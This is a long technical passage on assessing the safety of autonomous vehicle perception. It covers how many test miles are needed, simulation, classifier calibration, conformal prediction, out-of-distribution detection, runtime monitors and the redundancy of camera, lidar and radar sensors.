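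Suppose the goal is a car a hundred times safer than human drivers, and the claim is only that it is at least as safe as they are. If no deaths occur, the least favourable distribution puts probability *θ* on a car that just meets the goal and the rest on a car just worse than the human rate *p*. For 95% confidence the odds in favour of the better car must reach 19 to 1, and the distance needed is

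*n* = ln(19(1 − *θ*)/*θ*) / (*p* − *ε*)

| Confidence before driving that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

If the odds are even at the start that the system is reliable enough, the required testing is almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's figure. If the starting probability is 90%, it is a quarter of that. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also notes that high prior confidence could reduce the required testing to a feasible level.

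But 69 million clean miles are fairly weak evidence. A car just worse than human drivers would have a 47% chance of producing the same record. Most of the final confidence comes from the initial 90%, and an assessor who started at 95% would not need the test. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the initial confidence could come from simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means. This is more plausible for a circuit that stops the car when a computer fails than for anything that must first recognise a pedestrian. Littlewood and Strigini had warned that strong prior beliefs need a scientific foundation. Conservative Bayesian inference can't supply that foundation, although it does show how much the result depends on those beliefs.

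The method also assumes that every mile carries the same risk and that events in different miles are independent. Because it is cautious, it will never support a claim stricter than the original goal, however far the car drives without a death.

If a death occurs during testing, the theorem of Zhao and colleagues requires about 1.6 billion miles instead of 69 million for the same car with 90% prior confidence. The requirement rises this much because the assessor allowed for the possibility that a car meeting the goal is almost perfect, with one death in 10¹⁵ miles. A death would be nearly impossible in such a car, so it would be strong evidence that this car does not meet the goal.

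The details of each failure matter for a similar reason. Salako and Muhammad compared assessors whose log shows only that a safety monitor failed once with assessors whose log also shows whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. An assessor with the more detailed log may have believed beforehand that a good monitor almost never fails in that way. Unless the prior evidence rules this out, worst-case confidence drops to zero after one failure, and no amount of failure-free operation restores it. With the less detailed log, confidence can recover after a finite test. A calculation that looks cautious can therefore be dangerously optimistic because the log omits the type of failure.

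### When old miles stop counting

All of these calculations assume that the software stays the same, but developers change it often. If a fleet drives four million miles a week and receives an update every month, each version covers about 17 million miles. If a version causes no deaths over that distance, the 3/*n* rule puts the upper limit on its death rate at about 17 per 100 million miles, roughly 16 times the human rate. The fleet needs less than a week to cover the 3.9 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for injuries. A company can therefore find out quickly whether an update has made injuries much more common, but it can't do the same for deaths.

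Most updates change only part of the software, so throwing away the earlier record after each one would be wasteful. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no upper limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the old record survives. They start with the version that needed 69 million clean miles, and ask how much further a new version must drive to support the same claim. The answer depends on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse:

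| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80%, the new version needs more driving than the old one did from scratch. The assessor began with 90% confidence that the old version met the engineering goal, but knows the new one only through a comparison with the old. Direct evidence about the new version could greatly reduce the driving needed.

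The same table applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city. High confidence is easier to defend for a move between two sunny suburbs than for a move from Phoenix to a city with snow, trams and narrow streets. In either case, a developer who claims 99% confidence when the evidence supports only 80% reduces the required test distance by 151 million miles.

How much safer a car becomes when engineers fix the cause of an accident depends on how many causes there are. Suppose a fleet of autonomous cars causes one death per 100 million miles. If a single fault is responsible, repairing it removes the whole risk, but if 1,000 rare faults contribute equally, each repair removes only a thousandth of it. With 1,000 faults, the fleet would cause about three deaths in 275 million miles, and fixing the three faults responsible would leave 99.7% of the original death rate. Many perception failures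 probably resemble the case with many rare faults, because there are so many kinds of unusual scenes. A company may therefore correct the cause of an accident without making its car much safer.

### What simulation and staged tests add

Most miles contain nothing hazardous, and a simulator can leave them out. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing to reach their required reliability. A system that receives one input a day needs 1.3 years, because testers can skip the time between inputs. Butler and Finelli saw little use for this in flight control, where inputs arrive continuously, but dangerous encounters on a road are infrequent enough for skipping to work.

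Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars once every 100,000 miles. Testers would have to drive three billion miles to encounter 30,000 such children, but they can simulate the encounters alone. If the car avoids every child, the 95% upper confidence limit on its collision rate is one in 10,000 encounters, or one per billion miles.

The limit holds only if children run out as rarely as the testers assume, and if the simulated children vary in size, clothing and movement as real ones do. The simulated sensors must also cause the same errors as real ones. The test covers only the hazards the testers thought to include. If one real encounter in 10,000 involves something that the car never recognises and the simulator doesn't contain, three million simulated encounters without a failure will not reveal it.

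Simulated mileage is therefore a poor measure of evidence. Zhao and colleagues reported that Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020, more than the 8.8 billion that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed to measure a death rate. But nobody could estimate a death rate from those miles without knowing how well they represented real streets. Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation and scenario tests, but expected some uncertainty to remain before the cars went into public use.

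Simulation is more convincing when engineers check it against real driving. They can recreate real encounters in simulation and compare the simulated detector's errors with the real detector's, frame by frame. If the errors match on common scenes, engineers have some reason to trust the simulator on slightly rarer ones, though the rarest scenes have the fewest recordings to compare.

In a staged deployment, developers might start with a safety driver, then run a few empty cars on quiet streets, and add cars and harder streets as the record grows. Salako and Muhammad describe a version of this called confidence bootstrapping. A clean record supports a prediction about a limited future period, and safe operation during that period supports the next prediction.

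Littlewood and Strigini's rule for an observer with no other knowledge shows roughly how large the steps can be. After *t* miles without a serious accident, the chance of a further *t*/19 clean miles is 95%. A fleet with ten million clean miles could therefore drive about 530,000 more at that level of confidence before its developer reviewed the evidence. After 14 such steps the total mileage would have doubled, but the chance of completing them all without a serious accident would be about one half. Small steps limit what can happen between reviews, but they don't make the car safer. They help if the reviews pick up warnings such as near misses, and if each stage resembles the one before. The calculation is poorly suited to the move from a safety driver to an empty car, because the driver may have prevented accidents that would otherwise be in the record.

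### A separate estimate for each situation

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and keeps a separate reliability estimate for each instead of relying on an overall average. Each success or failure updates the estimates only for the situations in which it may have occurred. If the car calculates an 80% probability that it is in rain and a 20% probability that it is dry, a missed pedestrian counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in the dry. The evidence can come from test data or from shadow mode, in which the software processes real scenes without controlling the vehicle.

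They tried the method on a modern object detector, using a large public collection of American driving images. Each labelled person counted as one trial:

| Conditions | People found | People missed | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

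The overall figure matches the one for clear days and doesn't reflect the sharp drop in fog. The fog estimate is based on only 22 people, so the true share detected could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 44%. Even the top of that range is well below the detector's performance in clear weather, so a developer would have good reason to keep the car out of fog or collect more data there. The data included only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. A simple tally would give a success rate of zero, but the method gives 33% and marks the figure as highly uncertain.

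These are scores per person per image, and many of the people may have been distant or half hidden, so the scores can't be compared directly with a limit of one miss in a million encounters. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their method counts missing a distant pedestrian the same as missing one right in front of the car.

Estimating miss rates separately for each situation can make a requirement easier to check. If fog accounts for one in 10,000 hazardous encounters, a miss rate of one in 1,000 in fog adds only one miss per ten million hazardous encounters overall. Testers could support that rate with 3,000 hazardous encounters in fog without a miss. They would have to seek out fog, because ordinary driving would produce that many only after about 30 million hazardous encounters of all kinds. Someone who walks to work in fog every morning would still face a higher risk than average.

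The number of situations also grows quickly with the number of features considered. Ten features of a scene with three possible values each produce 59,049 combinations, and testing 3,000 encounters in each would require about 177 million encounters. Engineers can reduce the total by merging similar situations, but then they must assume that the detector is equally reliable throughout each merged group. That assumption may fail even in a narrow group such as clear nights, where most of the misses could involve people in dark clothes.

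The method also depends on correctly identifying the situation the car was in. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labelled some clear-day results as fog, the estimate for fog improved noticeably, because there was so little real fog data to outweigh them. Old results count as much as new ones, so a long good record could hide a recent decline. The overall estimate covers only the listed situations, so a detector could have an excellent, well-supported estimate for each and still fail in an unlisted one.

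## Can a classifier tell when it does not know?

A driverless car has nobody on board to notice when it misreads a scene, so its software has to detect some of its own errors. Engineers can add a runtime monitor, which checks, as the car drives, whether its other systems can still rely on perception. The simplest monitor uses the score the classifier already produces for the label it chose. A low score is a useful warning only if the classifier is wrong more often when its scores are low.

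### What a score of 90% should mean

A classifier is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 objects that it labels with 80% confidence, about 80 labels should be correct. Engineers usually measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a set of labelled test images into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

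ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ/*n*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

where *n*ᵦ is the number of images in a bin and *n* is the total. Suppose 800 labels have an average confidence of 95% and 90% of them are right, while another 200 have an average confidence of 60% and half are right. The ECE is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10, or 6 percentage points.

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the large networks of the time were badly overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53%, compared with 4.85% for a much smaller, older network. They tentatively suggest that this happens because training rewards a network for giving the correct label a high probability. Once the network gets nearly all the training images right, it can still improve its training score by becoming more confident, even though it makes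 many more mistakes on new images than on the training images.

They also found that a very simple correction, temperature scaling, works well. Before a network produces probabilities, it computes a raw score *z* for each category. It then converts these scores with the formula

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ/*T*) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

where *T*, the temperature, is normally 1. If the raw scores are 4 for pedestrian, 1 for cyclist and 0 for vehicle, the pedestrian gets a probability of 94%. With a temperature of 2, that falls to 74%. Engineers leave the trained network alone and choose the value of *T* that best fits the correct labels on a held-back set of examples. The ranking of the categories never changes, so accuracy stays the same. Temperature scaling cut the 110-layer network's ECE to 1.26%. For a 152-layer network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, it cut the ECE from 5.48%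 to 1.86%.

A classifier can have a low ECE and still have serious problems. Suppose it always reports 90% confidence, and is right 92% of the time in clear weather and 50% of the time in fog. If 5% of the test images show fog, it is almost perfectly calibrated across the whole test set. Because its confidence is the same for every image, it also can't help anyone decide which of its labels to doubt.

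### Confidence in changed conditions

Guo and colleagues assumed that the images used to choose the temperature come from the same source as those the classifier later processes. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested what happens when the sources differ. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths, to the test images from two standard collections. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling kept the calibration error low for slight distortions, but the error rose considerably for stronger ones.

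A single temperature corrects a network's average overconfidence on the data used to choose that temperature. Suppose that in clear weather a detector is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. In fog its accuracy falls to 60%, but it still reports 85% confidence. A higher temperature would correct the confidence in fog but make it too low in clear weather. Engineers could fit a separate temperature for fog if they had enough labelled examples, but the software would then have to recognise fog before applying it.

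Ensembles did better. An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks, each trained from a different random starting point, so its confidence falls when the networks disagree. Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks, though five gave most of the benefit. But when trained on handwritten digits, most methods, including ensembles, were still highly confident about images that were not digits. These networks were small by today's standards. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) recommends comparing newer designs after temperature scaling, because simple overconfidence can otherwise hide how they differ.

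### When to reject a label

If the probabilities are accurate, a formula known as Chow's rule gives the best point at which to reject a label. Let *p* be the probability of the top label, *C*ₑ the cost of acting on a wrong label and *C*ᵣ the cost of rejecting one, for example by stopping needlessly. Accepting the label has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*ₑ. Rejecting it is cheaper when

*p* < 1 − *C*ᵣ/*C*ₑ

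If an error is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should reject any label with a probability below 0.999. On a motorway, where a needless stop is dangerous, an error might be only 50 times as bad, and the threshold would fall to 0.98.

A threshold of 0.999 is only safe to use if the classifier is extremely well calibrated. Suppose it gives a confidence of 0.9995 to a group of labels, but only 99% of them are right. The car accepts them because the expected harm from each is calculated as half that of a needless stop, when it is really ten times that of a needless stop. The ImageNet network's average calibration gap was 1.86 percentage points even after temperature scaling, while the margin between 0.999 and certainty is only 0.1 points. The gap may be smaller than average at very high confidence, but engineers have to measure it there. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than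 one in 1,000 such labels is wrong, they need to check about 3,000 of them and find no errors.

This form of the rule also treats all errors as equally serious. If a classifier gives an object ahead a 60% probability of being a van, 39.95% of being a lorry and 0.05% of being a pedestrian, the rule rejects the label, even though the car should respond to a van and a lorry in much the same way. A better version weights the harm of each possible mistake by its probability and adds up the results. If confusing a van with a lorry does no harm and mistaking a pedestrian for a van is as bad as 1,000 needless stops, the expected harm of accepting "van" is half a needless stop. That is less than the one stop that rejecting the label would cause, so the car should carry on.

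### A guarantee from 999 examples

Conformal prediction avoids relying on the probabilities being accurate. It replaces the single label with a set of possible labels and guarantees how often the set will include the correct one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the standard procedure. With 999 labelled examples that played no part in training, and a target of 99%, it works as follows:

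1. Run the classifier on each example and record 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct label. A high result means that the classifier was badly wrong.
2. Sort the 999 results from lowest to highest and take the 990th, since 99% of 999 + 1 is 990. Suppose it is 0.97.
3. For each new object, keep every label with a probability of at least 1 − 0.97, or 0.03.

If the classifier gives a new object 90% for pedestrian, 8% for cyclist and 2% for vehicle, the set contains "pedestrian" and "cyclist", and the planner can prepare for both.

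The proof starts by ranking the new object's result, calculated for its correct label, together with the other 999. If all 1,000 objects come from the same source, the new result is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 1,000. It therefore has a 99% probability of being among the lowest 990, and whenever it is, the set includes the correct label. This holds regardless of the classifier's quality, but a poor classifier reaches 99% only by producing sets too large to be useful.

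The argument holds only if the 1,000 examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Road data easily break this condition. Nearly identical frames from one drive don't count as 999 separate examples, and examples collected in summer aren't exchangeable with those from a foggy November evening. Angelopoulos and Bates cover extensions for data that shift or drift. But to reweight old examples for new conditions, engineers must know how the conditions differ, and they can't know that for a situation nobody has foreseen.

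Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee applies only on average. If wheelchair users make up 1% of the people a car encounters, the prediction sets could include the correct label for everyone else and never for a wheelchair user, and the procedure would still reach its 99% target. In general, no method can guarantee coverage for every individual input.

Engineers can protect known groups by running the procedure separately for each. At 99% coverage, every group needs at least 99 labelled examples, because with fewer the procedure has to include every label. Covering all 59,049 combinations of ten three-valued scene features would take at least 5.8 million examples. The software would also have to assign each new object to the right group, which is difficult if the classifier struggles to recognise wheelchairs.

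The 99% is also an average over all the sets of 999 examples that engineers might have collected. With any one set, the true miss rate will usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%. To target one miss in a million, engineers would need at least 999,999 examples.

### Measuring unfamiliarity

If a classifier has no category for a mattress in the road, every label it could give is wrong, and neither Chow's rule nor conformal prediction handles this case. Out-of-distribution detection is meant for such inputs. It scores how familiar each input is and raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold.

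Some methods calculate the score from the classifier's outputs. The simplest uses the highest probability. Another uses the energy score,

*E* = *T* log Σ exp(*z*ₖ/*T*)

which depends on the size of the raw scores as well as the differences between them. Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 give a top probability of 94%, and so do raw scores of 0, −3 and −4. With *T* = 1, however, their energy scores are 4.07 and 0.07. A monitor that treats low scores as unfamiliar could flag the second object even though the classifier is equally confident about both.

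Other methods use the network's features, the list of numbers in its last layer before the output. Engineers record the average features *μ* of the training examples in each category and how the features vary together, expressed as a matrix Σ. For a new input with features *x*, they calculate

*d*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

for each category and take the smallest result. This measure, the squared Mahalanobis distance, counts a deviation more heavily in directions where the training examples hardly vary.

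*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that both approaches have a basic flaw. A network trained to distinguish cats from dogs learns whatever features separate them, and an aeroplane may resemble one of them in those features, so the network labels it confidently. An ordinary photograph of several objects may also get a low score because more than one label fits, although nothing in it is unfamiliar.

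Their experiments support this. Across 14 image classifiers, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, output-based scores failed to flag more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. In another test, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance ranked a random dog as less familiar than a random image from the trained classes only 53.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The network's training had not required features that separate dogs from cats.

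Several common remedies help less than engineers might hope. One is to train the network to be uncertain about a collection of odd images. This improved detection in most tests with new kinds of object but reduced accuracy by over 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed. A car trained this way could notice more unfamiliar objects, such as mattresses, but recognise fewer pedestrians in bad weather. Another remedy is to add a category for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but often failed to recognise hamsters and mice as unfamiliar.

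Even ensembles have a weakness in theory. Their members disagree partly because they have too little training data, so they disagree less as engineers collect more familiar examples, whether or not unfamiliar objects still exist. Larger networks with more varied training do better, and Li and colleagues recommend training them this way. But on a hard test, no method using the features of even a very large network could reduce the error to 5%.

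Findings differ on how well generative models, which learn what the training data look like instead of how to separate categories, detect unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues found that a modern image generator could fail badly at detecting unfamiliar images, and that a better model of the familiar data sometimes made detection worse. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports that a generative method was far better at detecting unfamiliar recordings of brain activity than the classifier's top probability, which hardly separated them from familiar ones. The two results are compatible because the data and the scoring methods differ, but engineers can't assume that a method that works on brain recordings will work on street scenes.

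### Why most alarms would be false

A monitor with much better scores than these could still be unusable because unfamiliar objects are rare. Suppose a car processes 10 frames a second and its monitor raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar frames, or about 1,800 times an hour. If one frame in 100,000 contains something unfamiliar and the monitor detects 95% of those, it raises a correct alarm about once every three hours, so only about one alarm in 5,000 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 familiar frames.

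Benchmarks can hide this problem because they contain a far higher proportion of unfamiliar images than a car would meet. A monitor may look excellent if it makes few mistakes separating 1,000 unfamiliar images from 1,000 familiar ones, but the same error rates produce the result above when unfamiliar images are rare.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by having the car respond only after several alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent from one frame to the next, a rule requiring five consecutive alarms would trigger falsely about once in four days of continuous driving. But whatever caused one false alarm, such as a shiny puddle, is usually still there in the next frame, a tenth of a second later. If each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, the rule would trigger falsely about 118 times an hour. Waiting for five frames also delays the car's response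 by up to half a second.

### What familiar data can teach

A better algorithm might reduce these errors, but there are mathematical limits to what any algorithm can learn about unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) worked out some of these limits in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as we like to the lowest error rate its family of classifiers can achieve. The same algorithm must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

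If any combination is possible, detection isn't learnable for any non-trivial family of classifiers. The difficulty comes from inputs that could be either familiar or unfamiliar. Suppose a certain blurred shape on the road could be a person lying down, which is a familiar category, or a rolled-up carpet, which is not. For any one classifier, the overall error rate is

(1 − *α*)*R*ᵢₙ + *αR*ₒᵤₜ

where *α* is the share of unfamiliar inputs, *R*ᵢₙ is the error rate on familiar inputs and *R*ₒᵤₜ is the error rate on unfamiliar ones. As *α* rises, this traces a straight line. The best possible error rate follows a bent line, because the best classifier treats the shape as a person when carpets are rare and as unfamiliar when they are common. The training data contain no carpets and don't reveal *α*, so an algorithm has to settle on one classifier and can't match the best result throughout.

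Their main positive theorem covers the usual case, where engineers work with a limited number of familiar datasets. If the inputs are bounded, as pixel values are, detection is learnable if and only if a compatibility condition holds. For each familiar dataset and any margin of error, however small, the family must contain a single classifier that comes within that margin of the lowest possible error both on the familiar data and on every kind of unfamiliar data allowed. Under this condition, engineers do not have to accept more error on one kind of data to reduce it on the other.

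Detecting unfamiliar inputs is realistic when they all look very different from familiar ones, as when a classifier of handwritten digits receives photographs of fabric. Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable in such cases with a suitable family of classifiers. When familiar and unfamiliar inputs look alike, it may not be. Streets contain many such inputs, including the person in a bulky carnival costume. An extended version of the work, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), reaches similar conclusions for a measure that doesn't depend on where engineers set the detection threshold, and advises against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

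Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider this theory too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. Fang and colleagues require a single guarantee on how quickly the error falls to hold in every case. Garov and Chaudhuri also consider a weaker standard, which lets the number of examples needed vary from case to case, and several of the negative results then become positive. This makes it less surprising that detectors often work. It helps less when an engineer must decide whether a particular detector has had enough examples, because the answer may depend on unknown facts about the unfamiliar data.

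### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong labels

Detecting unfamiliar inputs may also be the wrong goal. A car must detect wrong labels, and classifiers get some familiar objects wrong and some unfamiliar-looking ones right. To test how much this matters, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, simulated a perfect detector, which rejected every image from outside the original dataset and accepted every image from inside it. They used 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two networks. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the perfect detector typically still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. It missed more when the images were blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated.

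When Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness of a set of test photographs, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would reject all the brightened photographs, discarding about four correct labels for every wrong one. Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend judging monitors by the classifier errors they catch. Engineers usually build a monitor from all the classifier's training examples, including the few that it gets wrong. The researchers found that leaving those out raised the share of errors that one monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in the proportion of false alarms.

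One reply is that unfamiliarity is still a good warning when accuracy falls sharply. In the study of brain recordings, the classifier's performance on unfamiliar data dropped almost to chance, so rejecting those recordings prevented many errors. This argument is weak for the slightly brightened photographs because accuracy fell less.

Another reply is that a classifier may label an unfamiliar input correctly by luck. If engineers have never tested it on anything similar, they have no good reason to rely on the label, even if it is right. A designer who accepts this will deliberately reject some correct labels. This policy is reasonable for a drone choosing a landing site, but a taxi that followed it strictly might rarely move.

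Judging monitors by the errors they catch is also limited by the test data, which contain only what somebody thought to include. Guérin and colleagues suggest adding unfamiliar examples to the tests, which helps but doesn't remove the problem. They are right that the goal is to catch errors, but unfamiliarity and low confidence are both useful evidence of a possible error. The brain-recording study recommends using both because they detect different problems.

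### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues tested a combination of this kind on a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft (*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, 2026). They trained a small object detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway, drew a box that overlapped it too little, or drew a box around something else. Without a monitor, the detector made errors on 20.2% of the test images.

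They then added three monitors. The first checked whether the aircraft was within the operational design domain by comparing its position and angle with the limits of a normal approach. The second rejected an image if its brightness, saturation, edges or complexity were extreme compared with the training images. The third rejected a detection if the detector's internal features fell outside the range recorded for correct detections.

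The table gives the results per 1,000 images. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors accepted | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 46 | 156 | 159 | 19.6% |
| Input image | 41 | 161 | 150 | 19.9% |
| Internal features | 40 | 162 | 66 | 18.1% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 17.7% |

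Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement one another, since together they caught nearly half of the errors. But the monitors also rejected about 41% of all images, and most of the rejected outputs were correct. They caught 97 errors per 1,000 images, while rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught about 82. The detector was still wrong on more than one in six of the images that the monitors accepted. The feature monitor was the most selective, and 38% of its alarms were real, compared with 22% for each of the other two.

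The image monitor usually caught a much larger share of the errors when the images were clearly abnormal. In a further experiment, Dario and colleagues added blur, fog, noise or extra brightness to the images. With the heaviest noise, the detector failed on 81.6% of images. The image monitor rejected every image, while the feature monitor caught only about one error in 17. In heavy fog, the image monitor caught 96% of the errors, but it also rejected 94% of the correct outputs. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, it caught only 16% of the errors. The monitor of operating conditions could not detect any of these changes because it had data only on the aircraft's position and angle.

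Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like these still reject too many correct outputs for safety-critical use. The detector was small and the monitors were deliberately simple, so more advanced versions would probably do better. The test also treated each image separately, whereas an aircraft could compare the many images it receives during an approach.

Comparing several outputs is a promising alternative when engineers know how the outputs should fit together. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a method that satellite-navigation receivers use to find faulty signals. A network predicts where several points on the runway appear in the image and estimates its uncertainty about each. The monitor then checks whether a single aircraft position could explain all the points. On normal images, the mismatch closely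 followed the theoretical distribution. When the researchers moved the points at the far end of the runway by 184 metres, the mismatch distinguished the faulty cases from the normal ones. But this kind of check can't detect an error that leaves all the points consistent, such as mistaking a parallel runway of the same size for the right one.

Road vehicles can use similar checks over time. Dario and colleagues cite monitors that look for objects that keep changing labels or suddenly disappear. In Tempe, a monitor that counted label changes could have raised an alarm after the second change, 4.2 seconds before impact, when there was still time to stop the car. Whether such a monitor would have been practical depends on how often the labels of harmless objects changed on the same road.

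## How can the whole system stay safe when perception is wrong?

A runtime monitor catches only some of a classifier's errors, so the rest of the system has to limit the harm from the errors it misses. Designers can add a different kind of sensor, let a simple program override a complex one, and decide in advance what the vehicle will do when it can no longer rely on its perception.

### Several sensors, shared failures

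Each kind of sensor has its own weaknesses. Software has to estimate distance from camera images, and lidar gets few returns from small or faraway objects. Radar works in the dark and in most weather, but echoes off walls and barriers can make it detect objects that aren't there.

If two channels each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian about once in a million. But if 5% of each channel's misses come from causes that make both channels fail at once, the joint miss rate is at least 50 in a million, fifty times higher. Eliminating every other kind of miss would not bring the rate below that.

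Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a formula for two channels that each fail with a small probability *p*:

*P*(both fail) ≈ *ρp* + *p*²

Here *ρ* is the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. To see what values occur in practice, they trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or objects in photographs. When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.74. When each learned from a different half of the images, it was still between 0.57 and 0.66. Giving the two networks different structures made hardly any difference. At a correlation of 0.6, a second channel removes only about 40% of the failures. Special training could reduce the correlation to zero, but it also made each network less accurate.

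A camera and a lidar differ from each other much more than two networks that process the same photographs do. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same street scenes and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The last column below shows how often both detectors would miss the same object if their misses were independent.

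| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |

A detection counted only if its box overlapped the true one closely enough, so these miss rates include objects that were detected but reported slightly out of place. They are therefore not the rates at which a car would overlook something it might hit. The correlation at short range works out at about 0.16, far lower than the correlation between Gottschalk's networks. But if two channels each missed one pedestrian in 1,000 and their misses had this same correlation, both would miss the same person about 160 times as often as they would if their misses were independent.

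Some of the shared misses are easy to explain, since a van that hides a pedestrian from the camera usually hides her from the lidar too. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists other causes. Mud and insects can cover the window in front of any sensor, and salt and damp can corrode any housing. Vibration can shift sensors out of alignment, so that the software places the same object in two positions. Faults can also combine, as when fog arrives while a lidar's scanning mechanism is already failing. Training data can also cause shared misses. If engineers train the camera and lidar detectors on the same labelled scenes, and none contains a mattress, neither detector learns to recognise one. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) concludes that using different sensing principles can reduce such common influences but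 not remove them.

Many systems merge camera, lidar and radar data into a single description of the street. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that sensors combined this way overlap in coverage but are not independent, because software designed to use all three may not work properly with mud on one lens. Possenti and colleagues add that a merged system can hide a sensor failure without identifying which sensor has failed. The car then keeps driving with less protection than its designers assumed, and nobody finds out until a second sensor fails.

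The alternative is to build complete channels that can each detect a pedestrian without the others. If the car brakes whenever either of two channels reports an obstacle, it misses only what both miss, but it also brakes for the false alarms of both. If it has three channels and brakes only when at least two report an obstacle, a false alarm in just one has no effect. If each channel is wrong once in 1,000 cases and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong about three times in a million. Errors that share a cause make this rate higher too.

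The reduction in testing from checking each channel alone also depends on the channels being independent. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) therefore requires developers to analyse whether they are, and Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how many cases it would take to show independence statistically. For a target of one joint failure in a million, it would take roughly three million cases, about as many as testing the pair directly.

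### Are cameras enough?

Tesla has built its driving software around cameras alone, while Waymo's cars also carry lidar and radar. Supporters of the camera-only approach point out that people drive by sight, and that signs, signals and lane markings were designed for eyes. Cameras are cheap, so a company can put them on millions of cars and collect more training data. Extra sensors also produce conflicting readings, and a poor rule for choosing between them can discard the correct one.

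The comparison with people shows that cameras could be sufficient if software interpreted their images well enough, but not that today's software does. In Cao and colleagues' data, the lidar detector found 72% of the objects within 10 metres that the camera detector missed. The camera detector found two-thirds of those that the lidar detector missed, so neither sensor made the other redundant. The camera detector was the weaker of the two overall, so a stronger one would narrow the gap.

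A bigger difficulty is showing that a camera-only car is safe. Darkness and low sun affect all of its cameras, and if one network processes their images, they share its errors. The developer therefore has to show by direct testing that the network rarely misses anyone, whereas a developer with lidar can also use checks that don't depend on machine learning. That is a strong reason to pay for lidar in a car with nobody on board, at least until a camera-only fleet has a long enough safety record.

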